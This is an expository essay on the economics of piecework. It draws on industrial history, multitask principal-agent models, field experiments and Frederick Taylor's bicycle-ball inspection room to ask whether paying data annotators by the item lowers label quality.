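# Piece rates in industry and the quality of data annotation

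## Piecework, data annotation and what each counts

Piecework is work for which an employer pays a fixed sum per finished unit. From the eighteenth century until the last third of the twentieth, piecework and pay by the hour or day were the two main ways of paying factory workers. Data annotation is a much younger occupation, in which workers label, rate, transcribe or correct the material that developers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many annotators also earn by the piece. The best-known example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market that opened in 2005. *The Time Politics of Home-Based Digital Piecework* (Dubal, 2020) describes workers there who typically get a few cents for each small task and nothing for the time they spend looking for the next one.

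Critics of piecework have often complained that it led factories to produce plenty of goods, but of poor quality. In *The rise and fall of piecework*, Robert Hart (2016) argues that where quality is harder to measure than quantity, paying by the piece will probably lead to "an over-emphasis on quantity produced" and too little care over quality. If the same holds for annotation, annotators will raise whatever the client counts (items, speed, agreement scores) and let other aspects of label quality decline.

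Hart's claim is conditional, and it doesn't cover a factory that can measure quality as cheaply as quantity. A lot therefore depends on what the employer measures and how those measurements affect pay.

### Ways of paying a worker

A piece rate is pay per unit produced, regardless of how long the unit took, while a time rate is pay per hour or day. The British government's minimum-wage guidance, *NMWM08340*, lists "tasks performed" alongside pieces made and pieces processed, so the unit can be a data label as well as a physical object.

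Hart (2005), in *Piecework versus Timework in British Wartime Engineering*, gives a formula for weekly earnings under each system. A timeworker earns *w* × *h*, the hourly wage multiplied by the hours. A pieceworker earns *p* × Φ(*h*, *e*), where *p* is the piece rate and Φ is an index that depends on hours *h* and hourly effort *e*. Only the pieceworker's formula includes effort, which is the argument for piece rates. Neither formula includes quality, which affects a pieceworker's earnings only if somebody inspects the piece and refuses to count a bad one. Hart remarks in a footnote that a firm paying piece rates therefore has to spend more on inspecting output, while a firm paying time rates has to spend more on supervisors who stop people idling.

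To set a piece rate, a firm needs to know how long the job should take. It can find out through time study, in which an observer times the steps, traditionally with a stopwatch, and then adjusts the result. *Z94.17*, a glossary of work measurement from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), lists adjustments for the worker's pace, unavoidable delays, rest and personal needs.

Suppose the observer arrives at a standard of one minute per piece, and the firm wants an ordinary worker to earn $12 an hour. The piece rate is then 20 cents, and a worker who makes 75 pieces an hour earns $15. If the firm then lowers the rate to 16 cents, the same worker earns $12 again while still making a quarter more pieces than the standard. Lowering the pay per piece after workers have become faster is called rate cutting.

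*Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (Joiner and Kennedy, 1942) reports on interviews that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics held with union officials, employers and arbitrators. Managers in several plants told the Bureau that production rose 20 to 30 percent as soon as they promised not to change a piece rate for as long as the job lasted. Workers also doubted stopwatch timing, pointing out that the allowances for delay and fatigue were arbitrary and that the observer had to judge by eye whether the person being timed was slow, fast or average.

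Under measured day work in its usual sense, according to IISE, the firm pays a set hourly wage with no incentive element and compares the worker's performance with an established production standard. In a rarer sense, the firm resets the hourly wage each quarter according to the previous quarter's output. The worker in the example would earn $12 an hour regardless of output, but would have to answer to a supervisor for falling below 60 pieces. An annotator on an hourly wage with a quota of items is also doing measured day work. That annotator can be under a lot of pressure to work fast without any piece rate, so Hart's reasoning may apply there too.

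### The rise and decline of piecework

Hart's British figures come from the payrolls of the Engineering Employers' Federation, an association of engineering and metalworking firms. In 1926, 54% of the skilled and semi-skilled manual workers in those firms were on piece rates, and by 1942 the share was 74%. Hart and Roberts (2025), in *The Rises and Falls of Piecework-Timework Pay Differentials*, put the average for 1926 to 1965 at about two-thirds.

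Piecework reached its wartime peak as jobs became easier to count. Rearmament brought long production runs of identical munitions and aircraft parts, so a rate stayed useful once it was set. Skilled workers were scarce, and firms hoped to keep the best by paying them for what they produced. Managers also broke skilled trades into narrow, repetitive jobs that recruits could learn in weeks. This went furthest in sheet metal working, where Hart found that the share of pieceworkers rose from 11% in 1938 to 60% in 1942 as power presses replaced hand tools.

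By 2001–2005 only about 1% of process, plant and machine operatives in comparable British industries received piecework pay, and even that figure includes anyone who got tips. In American manufacturing the share fell from 30% in the 1930s to 14% in the 1980s and under 5% in 2003.

Hart gives poor quality a fairly small role in factories' move away from piecework, so that history offers the prediction only limited support. The cost of keeping rates up to date played a bigger role. Every new product or machine calls for new rates and a new negotiation, and if a firm keeps the old rates, the gains from better machinery go to its pieceworkers. Many firms found it cheaper to pay by the hour. Highly automated plants had less use for piece rates because the machine sets the pace. Just-in-time production, which aims to hold almost no stock, needs exact quantities, so a firm that wants 400 units has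 no reason to reward a worker for making 500.

Teamwork also contributed to the decline of piece rates. In the 1980s and 1990s American garment makers moved from lines on which each person sewed a single seam to groups that sewed most or all of a garment, so firms could not easily measure how much each person had contributed to a finished shirt. Team members also shared ideas, whereas pieceworkers have a reason to keep quicker methods to themselves, because employers may respond by lowering the rate. Other firms replaced piece rates with merit awards or profit sharing. Much of the work also moved abroad. The American shoe industry, which had paid nearly 90% of its workers by the piece before the Second World War, lost 88% of its jobs this way between 1966 and 2001. Garment and footwear piecework is still common in countries such as India and China.

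Hart discusses quality in relation to jobs that require both high output and a prescribed standard of finish. The sentence about over-emphasis appears there as theory, without measurements. Most of the other causes of piecework's decline would have operated even if every pieceworker had made flawless goods, so the decline is weak evidence that piecework damaged quality.

### What an annotator does

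An annotator labelling street photographs for a self-driving car has to draw a box around every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and choose a category for each. Most boxes take a second or two. It takes longer to spot a cyclist half hidden behind a van, or to decide whether a man pushing a bicycle is a cyclist or a pedestrian. If the annotator misses the hidden cyclist, the submitted file still looks complete. Dubal includes such labelling in the supply chain behind autonomous vehicles and notes that many workers in that chain do not know what their tasks are for.

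Rating a chatbot is closer to marking essays. The annotator reads a question and the chatbot's two answers, and picks the better one. Developers then train the chatbot to give the kind of answer annotators prefer. If the question is whether two medicines are safe to take together, one answer may be fluent but wrong and the other clumsy but right. An annotator who looks up the medicines might spend ten minutes, while one who goes by the feel of the prose spends thirty seconds, and the output is one click in both cases.

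Managers of this work often use four measures. Throughput is the number of items an annotator completes per unit of time. Time on task is the recorded time an annotator spends on an item. Agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item, and researchers often correct it for matches due to chance. Gold accuracy is how often an annotator correctly labels gold items, which have known answers and which the client mixes into the work.

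Factory engineers define "thruput" as the quantity of *acceptable* product that passes through a line in a given time, so defective parts do not count towards it. A simple count of submitted labels, by contrast, includes incorrect ones.

The checks determine whether a lapse affects the annotator's pay or standing. Quality that affects either is counted, and all other quality is uncounted. Finding the half-hidden cyclist is counted if the photograph is a gold item, but uncounted if it is an ordinary photograph that nobody will look at again. Gold items are mixed with ordinary photographs so that the annotator usually cannot tell which is which.

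### Piecework history as a forecast of crowd work

*Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) is the fullest attempt to use the history of piecework to understand online work in general, of which data labelling was one of the first forms. It considers what that history implies about how complex online work can become, how finely employers can divide it, and how workers and employers will get on.

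An early example of piecework dates from the nineteenth century, when George Airy needed astronomical tables for navigation at sea. He broke the calculations into simple steps, posted them to young men with a modest mathematical education, and paid for each completed piece. Two of the men did each calculation and another person compared their answers, which in effect measured agreement.

Arithmetic suits this treatment because whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on who checks it. Alkhatib and his co-authors argue that piecework stayed within tasks of that general kind because employers had to be able to measure and price the job and evaluate the result quickly and accurately. The Santa Fe Railway did this for its repair shops in the early twentieth century by employing piecework clerks, inspectors and efficiency experts and setting a standard time for each task. Nobody could have done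 the same for scientific research. Alkhatib and his co-authors rely on Hart's sentence about quantity and quality for the limit on evaluation.

Software has improved the measurement of work much more than its evaluation. Stopwatch studies were laborious, but an online platform can record every click, scroll and keystroke at almost no cost. Alkhatib and colleagues wrote that algorithms were worse than people at judging subjective work, and that reputation scores on crowd-work platforms were notoriously inflated. They expected the difficulty of verifying work to keep limiting the complexity of crowd work unless somebody solved it. This is awkward for annotation because speed is cheap to measure and quality is expensive to measure, which is exactly the condition in Hart's "if".

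The judgement about algorithms dates from 2017. Language models can now grade much written work, so the gap is surely narrower. It probably remains widest on the items for which developers still hire people, because they hire them largely where they don't trust the machine's answer.

They give the jump from 11% to 60% as a figure for metal workers in general, but in Hart's paper it covers only sheet metal working. They also say piecework collapsed almost as fast as it rose, but Hart and Roberts show that its share in British engineering was still above 55% in 1965. These corrections don't undermine the forecast, because it depends on measurement and not on the speed of the decline.

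They remark in passing that less was written about the quality of historical pieceworkers' output than is now written about the quality of crowd work. This is more troubling for anyone who wants to use the industrial record. Quality may have been better, because a foreman knew the workers by sight and a worker who lost a place for bad work could not easily find another. Or a few spammers running scripts may have given crowd workers an undeserved bad reputation, or anonymity itself may breed distrust. The thin record is consistent with all of these explanations, and also with poor quality that nobody wrote down.

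### Three claims in one prediction

The prediction about annotators bundles together three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

One claim is that piece rates raise output. British engineering pieceworkers earned on average 16% more per hour than timeworkers between 1926 and 1942, though some of that gap reflects the tendency of fast workers to choose piecework rather than the effect of the pay. Fear of rate cuts also leads pieceworkers to limit their output, as the jump in output after managers promised stable rates suggests, and workers who are deliberately holding back have little need to skimp on quality.

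Another claim is that piece rates lower the quality of work in ways that are not counted. A rise in output does not prove this, because a faster worker may only be wasting less time. The claim is also hard to test. To test it, a researcher needs a measure of quality that did not affect the workers' pay or standing. Firms seldom collect one, since a firm that measures quality generally wants to act on the result.

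Annotation differs from factory piecework in ways that may limit the comparison. Some differences make the annotator's position seem worse. Hart and Roberts report that British engineering firms guaranteed pieceworkers the basic hourly rate of a timeworker, so a careful, slow worker still earned at least that much. Mechanical Turk guarantees no minimum, and a client can refuse to pay for a task after the worker has done it. A crowd worker can also serve a dozen clients in a day, none of whom knows more than an account number. The product differs too. An inspector with a gauge can show that a bolt is defective because it does not fit the nut, but when two careful annotators disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, it may not be clear that either has made a mistake.

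## Why paying for quantity might lower quality

Economists have formalized Hart's argument about quantity and quality as the multitask problem, in which rewarding one measured part of a job may draw effort away from the parts that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with schoolteachers. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to factory piece rates.

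Their model belongs to a family in which a principal (here the employer) hires an agent (the worker) whose actions the principal cannot fully see. Earlier models in this family usually had a single type of effort, so pay affected only how hard the agent worked. Theirs has several types, so pay also affects what the agent focuses on. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies a model from the same family to people who rate chatbot answers, where the hidden action is the quality of their annotation.

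George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) reached a related conclusion with a different model. In Baker's model, the worker adjusts effort to the situation, and an imperfect performance measure leads the worker to put effort into the wrong situations. An annotator might notice that one photograph in fifty needs special care, but paying per finished photograph gives the annotator no reason to slow down for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the two models are mathematically close, because choosing how hard to work in each situation is like choosing how hard to work on each task.

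### The model with two kinds of effort

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) use a simple form of the model in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, then test it in Chinese factories by secretly inspecting quality. The worker chooses how much effort to put into quantity, *e*₁, and into quality, *e*₂. The employer sees only quantity and pays γ + α*e*₁, where γ is a fixed sum and α is the piece rate. Effort costs the worker *C*(*e*₁, *e*₂), the money value of the tiredness, strain and boredom it causes. The worker chooses *e*₁ and *e*₂ to maximize pay minus this cost.

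If α is zero, the worker still does something, because sitting idle is boring and many people care about their employer. The cost is therefore lowest at some positive level of both efforts. This level is the unpaid baseline, where "unpaid" means that the wage does not depend on it.

Write *C*₁ for the cost of a little more quantity effort and *C*₂ for the cost of a little more quality effort. The cross-derivative *C*₁₂ measures how much extra effort of one kind raises the cost of adding more of the other. When *C*₁₂ is positive, the two efforts compete. At the worker's best choice,

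*C*₁ = α and *C*₂ = 0.

A worker paid by the piece puts effort into quantity until the pay for a little more would only just make up for the added burden. Effort on quality earns nothing, so the worker supplies it only up to the point where more would start to be a burden.

Now suppose the employer raises α slightly. Both conditions must still hold afterwards, so the changes in effort, d*e*₁ and d*e*₂, must satisfy

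*C*₁₁d*e*₁ + *C*₁₂d*e*₂ = dα

*C*₁₂d*e*₁ + *C*₂₂d*e*₂ = 0.

The lower equation gives d*e*₂ = −(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)d*e*₁. Putting that into the upper one gives

d*e*₁/dα = *C*₂₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

d*e*₂/dα = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²).

Hong and colleagues assume that the cost function is strictly convex (roughly, that each further bit of effort is harder on the worker than the last), which makes *C*₂₂ and the denominator positive. Quantity effort therefore always rises with the piece rate. Quality effort falls whenever *C*₁₂ is positive, because working faster then makes care more tiring and the worker takes less of it. Taking less care makes speed less tiring, so the worker speeds up a little more.

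### A worked example

Take an annotator whose unpaid baseline is 10 units of quantity and 10 of quality. Let *x* and *y* be the departures from those baselines, and let the cost of effort be

½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*,

where *k* is the cross-derivative and lies between −1 and 1. With a piece rate of 3, the two conditions become *x* + *ky* = 3 and *y* + *kx* = 0. Their solution is *x* = 3/(1 − *k*²) and *y* = −*kx*.

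| Pay on top of the fixed sum | *k* | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any | 10 | 10 |
| 3 per unit of quantity | 0.5 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 per unit of quantity | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 per unit of quantity | −0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 per unit of quantity, 1.5 per unit of quality | 0.5 | 13 | 10 |

When *k* is 0.5, producing 14 units while keeping quality at 10 would cost the annotator 8. Lowering quality to 8 reduces that cost to 6 for the same pay. In the bottom row, the employer also pays 1.5 per unit of quality, which is just enough to remove the incentive to lower quality, but quantity falls by one unit.

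Measured day work can lower quality as much as piece rates can. If the employer pays by the hour and enforces a quota of 14 units, workers still meet it with the least effort by letting quality fall to 8.

The employer can also respond by lowering the piece rate. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate is *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of quantity and *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of quality. If *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, quantity is worth 3 and quality is worth 4, the best piece rate is 1. If quality is worth 6, the best rate is zero, and the employer does best to pay a fixed wage even though it can count output perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as one reason fixed wages are so common.

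Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a harsher case, in which the worker cares only about the total amount of attention the work takes. Any piece rate, however small, then leads the worker to put no effort into the unmeasured task. In their example, a home-remodelling contractor offered a bonus for finishing on time would stop bothering about courtesy and attention to detail. Annotation is probably less extreme, since even a careless annotator usually has to look at the photograph to draw a box.

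### When quality would hold up

The prediction that paying for quantity lowers quality assumes that the employer does not observe quality, that effort spent on quantity reduces effort spent on quality, and that people do some good work without extra pay. If any of these assumptions is false, quality need not fall.

An employer who inspects the work and penalises mistakes is in effect paying for quality, as in the bottom row of the table. Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tested how much checking this requires. They gave university students internships in Shenzhen typing survey answers into a computer, and 59 students completed the programme. Another firm had already typed and checked the same answers, so software could find almost every error.

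The interns earned 50 yuan a day for the first seven working days of the experiment and then 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a manager checked their work. Each day, managers had a 50% chance of checking each intern on the morning shift and a 10% chance of checking each intern on the afternoon shift. An intern who typed 50 questionnaires with 4% of the entries wrong would earn 60 yuan if no manager checked the work and 56.40 yuan if one did.

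| Shift | Errors, daily wage | Errors, piece rate | Words a day, daily wage | Words a day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

Errors rose slightly under light checking and fell slightly under heavy checking, and the difference between the two changes was statistically significant. No shift stayed on the daily wage, so practice or boredom may have affected both changes, but neither would easily explain why errors rose in one case and fell in the other. The fines were small. For the intern in the example, a 50% chance of a check meant an expected loss of 1.80 yuan on 60.

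A quality check protects only the parts of the work it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that if a factory secures the quality of its product, pieceworkers may start to mistreat shared machines instead. In annotation, gold items likewise protect only the kinds of accuracy they test.

The prediction also fails if working faster does not make annotators less careful. With *k* at zero, quality stays at 10, and with *k* at −0.5 it rises to 12. An annotator who learns the labelling rules thoroughly may work both faster and more accurately, because they have to look up and guess less. Workers with slack may also improve on both counts, and Heywood and colleagues think it unlikely that people on time rates are working at their limit. In practice, *k* probably varies with pace, since a drowsy annotator may label better when hurried a little but worse when hurried a lot.

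A piece rate can lower quality only if annotators were already doing some good work that they weren't specifically paid for. If an annotator on a fixed wage already clicks at random, quality can't fall any further, and a piece rate just produces more random clicks. The prediction that quality will drop would then fail, because the labels were already bad before the change in pay.

Strong personal standards can protect quality too. Suppose the annotator in the example finds it five times as unpleasant to depart from the baseline quality, so that the ½*y*² term becomes 2.5*y*². With *k* at 0.5, a piece rate of 3 now lowers quality only from 10 to about 9.7. The results for the Shenzhen interns loosely fit this idea. Interns who found the work more meaningful made fewer errors and typed more words, about 700 more a day for each point on a scale from 0 to 4. But the interns reported these attitudes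 themselves, and the experiment did not assign them, so the link may partly reflect ability.

### When a piece rate suggests that someone is checking

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, question the standard model's assumption that workers know how well the employer can monitor them. A new worker often doesn't know, and may take the pay scheme as a clue. Counting each person's output costs money, and an employer who can do it cheaply may also be good at spotting poor work. A worker offered a piece rate may therefore conclude that careless work is risky.

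This can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose an annotator who sees a piece rate of 3 also expects to lose 3 for every unit by which quality falls short of some high standard. Although the two efforts compete, quantity and quality both settle at 12 when *k* is 0.5, compared with 10 each for an annotator on a fixed wage who expects no checks.

The laboratory experiment tested this inference on undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who played managers and workers for points. Each of the 18 sessions had ten students and 40 rounds, and managers and workers were randomly paired again every round. A manager had a 25% chance of being a good monitor. Good monitors could offer a piece rate for free, and their workers automatically lost 30 points for low quality. The other managers had to pay 40 points to offer a piece rate and could not punish low quality. Workers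 saw the pay scheme but not the manager's type, and chose a quantity and a quality, each either 1 or 2.

A worker on a piece rate who chose high quantity and low quality earned 40 points under a manager who was a poor monitor but only 10 under a good one. Choosing high quantity and high quality earned 20 under either. In half the sessions, a computer picked the pay scheme at random, so a piece rate gave workers no information about how well the manager monitored, and choosing high quantity and low quality earned 32.5 points on average. In the other half, managers picked the scheme. Good monitors chose the piece rate in 72% of rounds and poor monitors in 1%, so a piece rate was a reliable sign that the manager was a good monitor.

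The students responded much as the theory predicts. Average quality was 1.5 under flat pay and 1.2 under piece rates when the computer chose, but 1.3 and 1.8 when the managers chose. Quantity roughly doubled under piece rates in both cases. These figures come from sessions in which students kept the same role, but sessions in which they swapped roles gave similar results. The experimenters built the link between cheap counting and good inspection into the rules, so the game can't show how common that link is among real employers.

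In the main field experiment, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues hired temporary workers through an agency to pack fundraising letters for a charity. The job lasted two days, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. Thirty-five earned a flat $9 an hour, while 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. Each worker had to match letters to address labels, insert the right materials, and look up addresses in a long list to prevent duplicates. Assistants later checked every envelope without knowing how each worker was paid.

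| Average per worker | Flat wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per envelope, such as a wrong address label | 0.034 | 0.0032 |
| Other packing errors per envelope | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Recording errors per envelope | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The drop in recording errors is the most convincing result, because looking up addresses was simple but slow, which made it the obvious place to cut corners. This drop remained significant after adjustment for the day and the workers' backgrounds. The drop in critical errors became only marginally significant after the same adjustment, and the drop in other packing errors was not significant at all.

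Output did not rise, however. The difference of about one envelope an hour was well within chance, so the piece rate does not seem to have created the rush that is supposed to harm quality. Workers earned only 20 cents for each extra envelope, on top of a guaranteed $8 an hour. The experiment shows that a weak piece rate can go with better work, but not that it can raise both quantity and quality.

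Pieceworkers also earned about $10.60 an hour, and might have taken more care out of gratitude for the extra $1.60. To check, the researchers promised another group between $9 and $18 an hour and then paid the full $18. The 27 workers in that group made 0.33 recording errors per envelope, against 0.52 for 28 workers on $9. The difference was not significant after adjustment, and packing errors barely differed. Gratitude therefore looks like a poor explanation for the pieceworkers' extra care, since their raise was much smaller, although the samples are too small to rule it out.

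Al-Ubaydli and colleagues say that their model has more than one equilibrium and that other assumptions could produce other results. The model also depends on workers being unsure how closely the employer checks. Workers on a two-day job stay unsure, but someone who has worked for the same client for months can learn which mistakes nobody notices, and the ordinary trade-off between quantity and quality should then return.

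The signal also depends on counting being expensive for employers who are bad at checking. Online platforms remove that expense, so a client who cannot judge labels can pay by the piece as easily as one with excellent inspectors. When every client pays by the task, annotators cannot infer from the pay scheme which clients check their work. This resembles the laboratory sessions in which the computer selected the pay scheme, where piece rates lowered quality.

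## Frederick Taylor's bicycle-ball inspectors

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor based his system of factory management on time study. He wanted people to work faster, but he agreed with critics of piecework that workers paid for quantity tend to let quality slip. In 1897 he reorganized a room of women who checked steel balls for four kinds of defect, a job much like data annotation. By his account, they then worked far faster and missed fewer defects.

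### The differential rate

Taylor's usual pay scheme was the differential piece rate, under which a worker who completed a set daily task earned a higher price for every piece than one who fell short. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes its first use, in 1884 at the Midvale Steel Works. Machinists there were turning four or five steel forgings a day on a lathe, at 50 cents each. Taylor timed the steps of the job, added up the shortest times and concluded that a man could turn ten a day. He then offered 35 cents a piece to anyone who did so and 25 cents a piece to anyone who turned fewer.

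A man who turned nine forgings now earned $2.25, and a man who turned ten earned $3.50, so the tenth forging added $1.25 to his pay. The firm also gained. Running the lathe cost $3.37 a day at either speed, and the total cost per forging fell from $1.17 to 69 cents.

During the wage cuts of 1893, the firm mistakenly replaced the two prices with a flat 25 cents per forging, and output fell to six to eight a day. Taylor calls this the best possible demonstration of the differential's value, but the evidence is weaker than that because the pay for ten forgings had also dropped, from $3.50 to $2.50. He gives no defect rate for the forgings at either speed.

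### Checks before speed

The Simonds Rolling Machine Company of Fitchburg, Massachusetts (Taylor spells it "Symonds") made balls for bicycle bearings. According to Copley's biography *Frederick W. Taylor* (1923), the directors gave Taylor sole control of the shop in December 1896. He began by putting the grinding departments on piece rates. Production rose from 5 million balls a month to 17 million, with the same number of men and the same machinery.

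About 120 women inspected the polished balls before they were boxed. Each woman laid a row of balls on the back of her left hand, in the crease between two fingers, and rolled them under a strong light. With a magnet in her right hand she picked out any that were dented, soft, scratched or fire-cracked. An untrained eye could not see most of these flaws. The women worked ten and a half hours a day, with a half day on Saturday, for $3.50 to $4.50 a week.

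Taylor set up his checks on quality before he tried to raise output. Each day four of the most trusted inspectors re-examined lots that regular inspectors had finished the day before. The foreman first changed the number on each lot, so these "over-inspectors" did not know whose work they were checking and could not protect a friend. The chief inspector then re-examined one of their lots.

Re-inspection catches only the defects that the next person notices, and an over-inspector could also pass a lot without really looking. So every two or three days the foreman made up a special lot from a counted number of perfect balls and a recorded number with each kind of defect. The inspectors could not tell it from ordinary work. Annotation projects use gold items for the same purpose.

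If each over-inspector took one lot a day from a different worker, an inspector in a room of 120 could expect a check about once in 30 working days. After the room shrank to 35 inspectors, she could expect one about every nine working days, a daily chance of 11%. This is close to the 10% chance at which errors rose slightly among the student typists in Shenzhen, but the typists risked only a small fine, and a careless ball inspector could lose her job.

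### How Taylor raised the speed

Taylor then introduced what he called improved day work. The foreman kept a daily record of each woman's quantity and quality. He raised the wages of those who did well on both, lowered the wages of those who fell short, and dismissed the persistently slow or careless. Pay already depended on accuracy before the inspectors went on piece rates.

Sanford Thompson, a time-study specialist, timed the inspectors with a stopwatch and found that the women spent a good part of the day talking or idle. Managers moved their seats far apart to stop the talking, shortened the day and added breaks. The women had earlier voted unanimously against a shorter day at the same daily pay. Copley thinks they feared that a shorter day would lead to other changes, as it did.

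Thompson also chose which women would stay. Taylor's other book of 1911, *The Principles of Scientific Management*, explains that Thompson looked for a low "personal coefficient", meaning a short delay between seeing something and reacting to it. Many of the most intelligent, hardest-working and trustworthy inspectors lost their jobs because they reacted too slowly, and the plant had no other work open to women.

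The inspectors' new piece rate also had a differential, but it rewarded accuracy instead of output. A woman earned more by inspecting more balls, and the over-inspectors' findings on her lots determined whether she got the higher price per ball. Taylor does not give the prices. If the higher price was a quarter more than the lower one, a woman who earned $7.50 a week at the higher price would have earned $6 for inspecting the same number of balls carelessly. Because the price applied to every ball, a fast worker lost more by being careless than a slow one did, whereas a flat fine would have taken the same amount from both. Managers also measured each woman's output every hour and sent an assistant to anyone who had fallen behind.

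### Faster work and fewer missed defects

Thirty-five women ended up doing the work of 120. They worked eight and a half hours a day and earned between $6.50 and $9.00 a week. Based on the midpoint of each pay range, the weekly wage bill fell from about $480 to about $270, which left a good deal of money for over-inspectors and clerks.

Taylor also followed ten experienced inspectors, all working on balls three-sixteenths of an inch across. Judging by when he worked at the plant, these records are from 1897.

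| Month | Hours a day | Pay | Change in daily output | Daily output (March = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10½ | Day wage | – | 100 |
| June | 10½ | Improved day wage | about +33% | 133 |
| July | 10½ | Piece rate | +37% | 182 |
| August | 9½ | Piece rate | +33% | 242 |
| September | 8½ | Piece rate | +0.08% | 242 |

By September the ten women were inspecting 2.42 times as many balls a day as in March, and almost three times as many an hour.

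Accuracy improved as well. The balls sold under the old day work included 58% more defective ones than the balls sold under piece rates. For every 100 defective balls that got past the pieceworkers, 158 had got past the day workers, so the new system cut missed defects by 58/158, or about 37%. *Shop Management* calls this a gain in accuracy of one-third. *The Principles of Scientific Management* gives the gain as two-thirds, perhaps because someone rounded the 58% up.

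Taylor's fractions do not show what share of the defects the inspectors caught. Suppose 1,000 defective balls reached the room under each system. If the day workers missed 79 and the pieceworkers missed 50, the share caught rose from 92% to 95%. If they missed 790 and 500, it rose from 21% to 50%. Both cases fit Taylor's 58%, but the difference would have mattered a great deal to a bicycle maker. The foreman's special lots could have settled the question, because he knew how many defects he had put in, but Taylor published no results from them.

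### Too many changes at once

Taylor changed the pay, hours, seating, supervision and workforce within a few months, and his two books differ on which change mattered most. *The Principles of Scientific Management* gives most of the credit to selecting women with quick reactions, but the output figures suggest that selection mattered less than the other changes. If 35 women did the work of 120, output per worker rose by a factor of 3.43. Among the ten experienced inspectors, who were there throughout, it rose by a factor of 2.42. If they were typical of the women who stayed, replacing the others accounts for a further factor of only about 1.4. They may not have been typical, since Taylor describes them as good inspectors and they had kept their jobs through the dismissals.

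He attributes the 37% jump between June and July to piece rates. But according to a letter Copley prints, the general manager resigned on 28 June on three days' notice and took every foreman and assistant foreman with him. The inspectors therefore got a new pay scheme and new supervision at almost the same time. Thompson thought that part of the 33% gain in August, when the day became an hour shorter, came from the women growing more expert now that extra effort earned them money.

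In 1912, Josephine Goldmark of the National Consumers' League asked Taylor for evidence on shorter hours. He replied that output had always risen when hours fell, but that so many other things had changed that it was very hard to prove how much of the increase was due to the shorter hours.

The fall in missed defects also has another possible explanation. The comparison was between balls boxed under the two systems, and the number of bad balls in a box depends on how many reach the inspectors as well as how many they catch. Taylor's team was also improving the balls. Wrege (1998), in *Letter to the Editor*, reports that the engineer Henry Gantt designed a new hardening machine for the plant, and bad hardening can leave a ball soft or cracked. If the later boxes held better-hardened balls, the hardening accounts for some of the 37%. But the grinders were working more than three times as fast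 as before and may have sent through more scratched balls, in which case the inspectors did better than the figure suggests.

### How far to trust Taylor

Almost everything known about the inspection room comes from Taylor or Thompson. Taylor was selling a system of management, and he also owned shares in the company and had persuaded friends and relatives to buy some.

Taylor's accounts sometimes contradict each other and even themselves. *Shop Management* describes the shorter day as coming before the piece rate, but its monthly figures put the piece rate in July and the first cut in hours in August. It mentions two ten-minute breaks a day, while the later book mentions four. It describes the dismissed women as lazy and unpromising, but the later book counts some of the best workers among them. The account of the forgings is also inconsistent. In an 1895 paper quoted in *Shop Management*,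 Taylor wrote that the men had turned ten a day almost without fail for more than ten years, up to the time of writing. *Shop Management* also reports that output fell to between six and eight a day after the change of 1893.

Other people may have drafted parts of Taylor's account. Wrege, a historian who spent more than thirty years studying Taylor, found that Taylor's associate Morris Cooke, a former newspaper reporter, wrote most of *The Principles of Scientific Management* and added colour to its stories. *Shop Management* drew on Thompson's reports, which makes it the better source for Fitchburg, since Thompson managed the inspectors. A separate statement by Thompson gives the same output figures for August and September, but he and Taylor presumably used the same records, so the match is better evidence of careful copying than of accurate counts.

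More seriously, Wrege accuses Taylor of pushing out an assistant, Edmund Lewis, and planting false evidence to hide Lewis's discovery. In October 1898, at the Bethlehem Iron Company, Lewis accidentally discovered that very high heat made steel tools cut faster. Taylor and a colleague patented the process. One set of typed records of the October experiment carries the name of the Bethlehem Steel Company, which did not exist until March 1899, and omits the cutting times that another set includes. Wrege also found a handwritten summary of the test in court files and matched the writing to Lewis's letters.

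None of this concerns bicycle balls, and Wrege does not dispute the inspection figures. He accepts that Taylor, unable to get a better grinding machine, relied on careful inspection at Fitchburg. Other historians are kinder to Taylor's movement. Nyland, for example, argues that most modern scholars outside socialist countries have seriously misunderstood it. But his argument is about the movement's place in economic history and is not evidence of how many cracked balls the women missed in 1897.

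Outsiders soon lost the chance to check Taylor's results, because the owners shut the plant in the summer of 1898, after the price of balls had fallen from $3 a thousand in April 1897 to 75 cents in May 1898. By the time Drury followed up the movement's famous early successes in *Scientific Management* (1915), the company no longer existed, and he was told that it had never adopted much of the system. Drury repeats the figure of 35 women doing the work of 120 but warns against treating such results as exact. Men who had once estimated that similar methods saved the Santa Fe Railway more than a million dollars a year now smiled at their own estimate.

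The large rise in output is probably real, since two people who were there describe it in detail and the monthly increases multiply correctly to 2.42. The fall in missed defects is less certain because Taylor gives it as a percentage, without the number of balls examined or defects found.

### Quality that already counted

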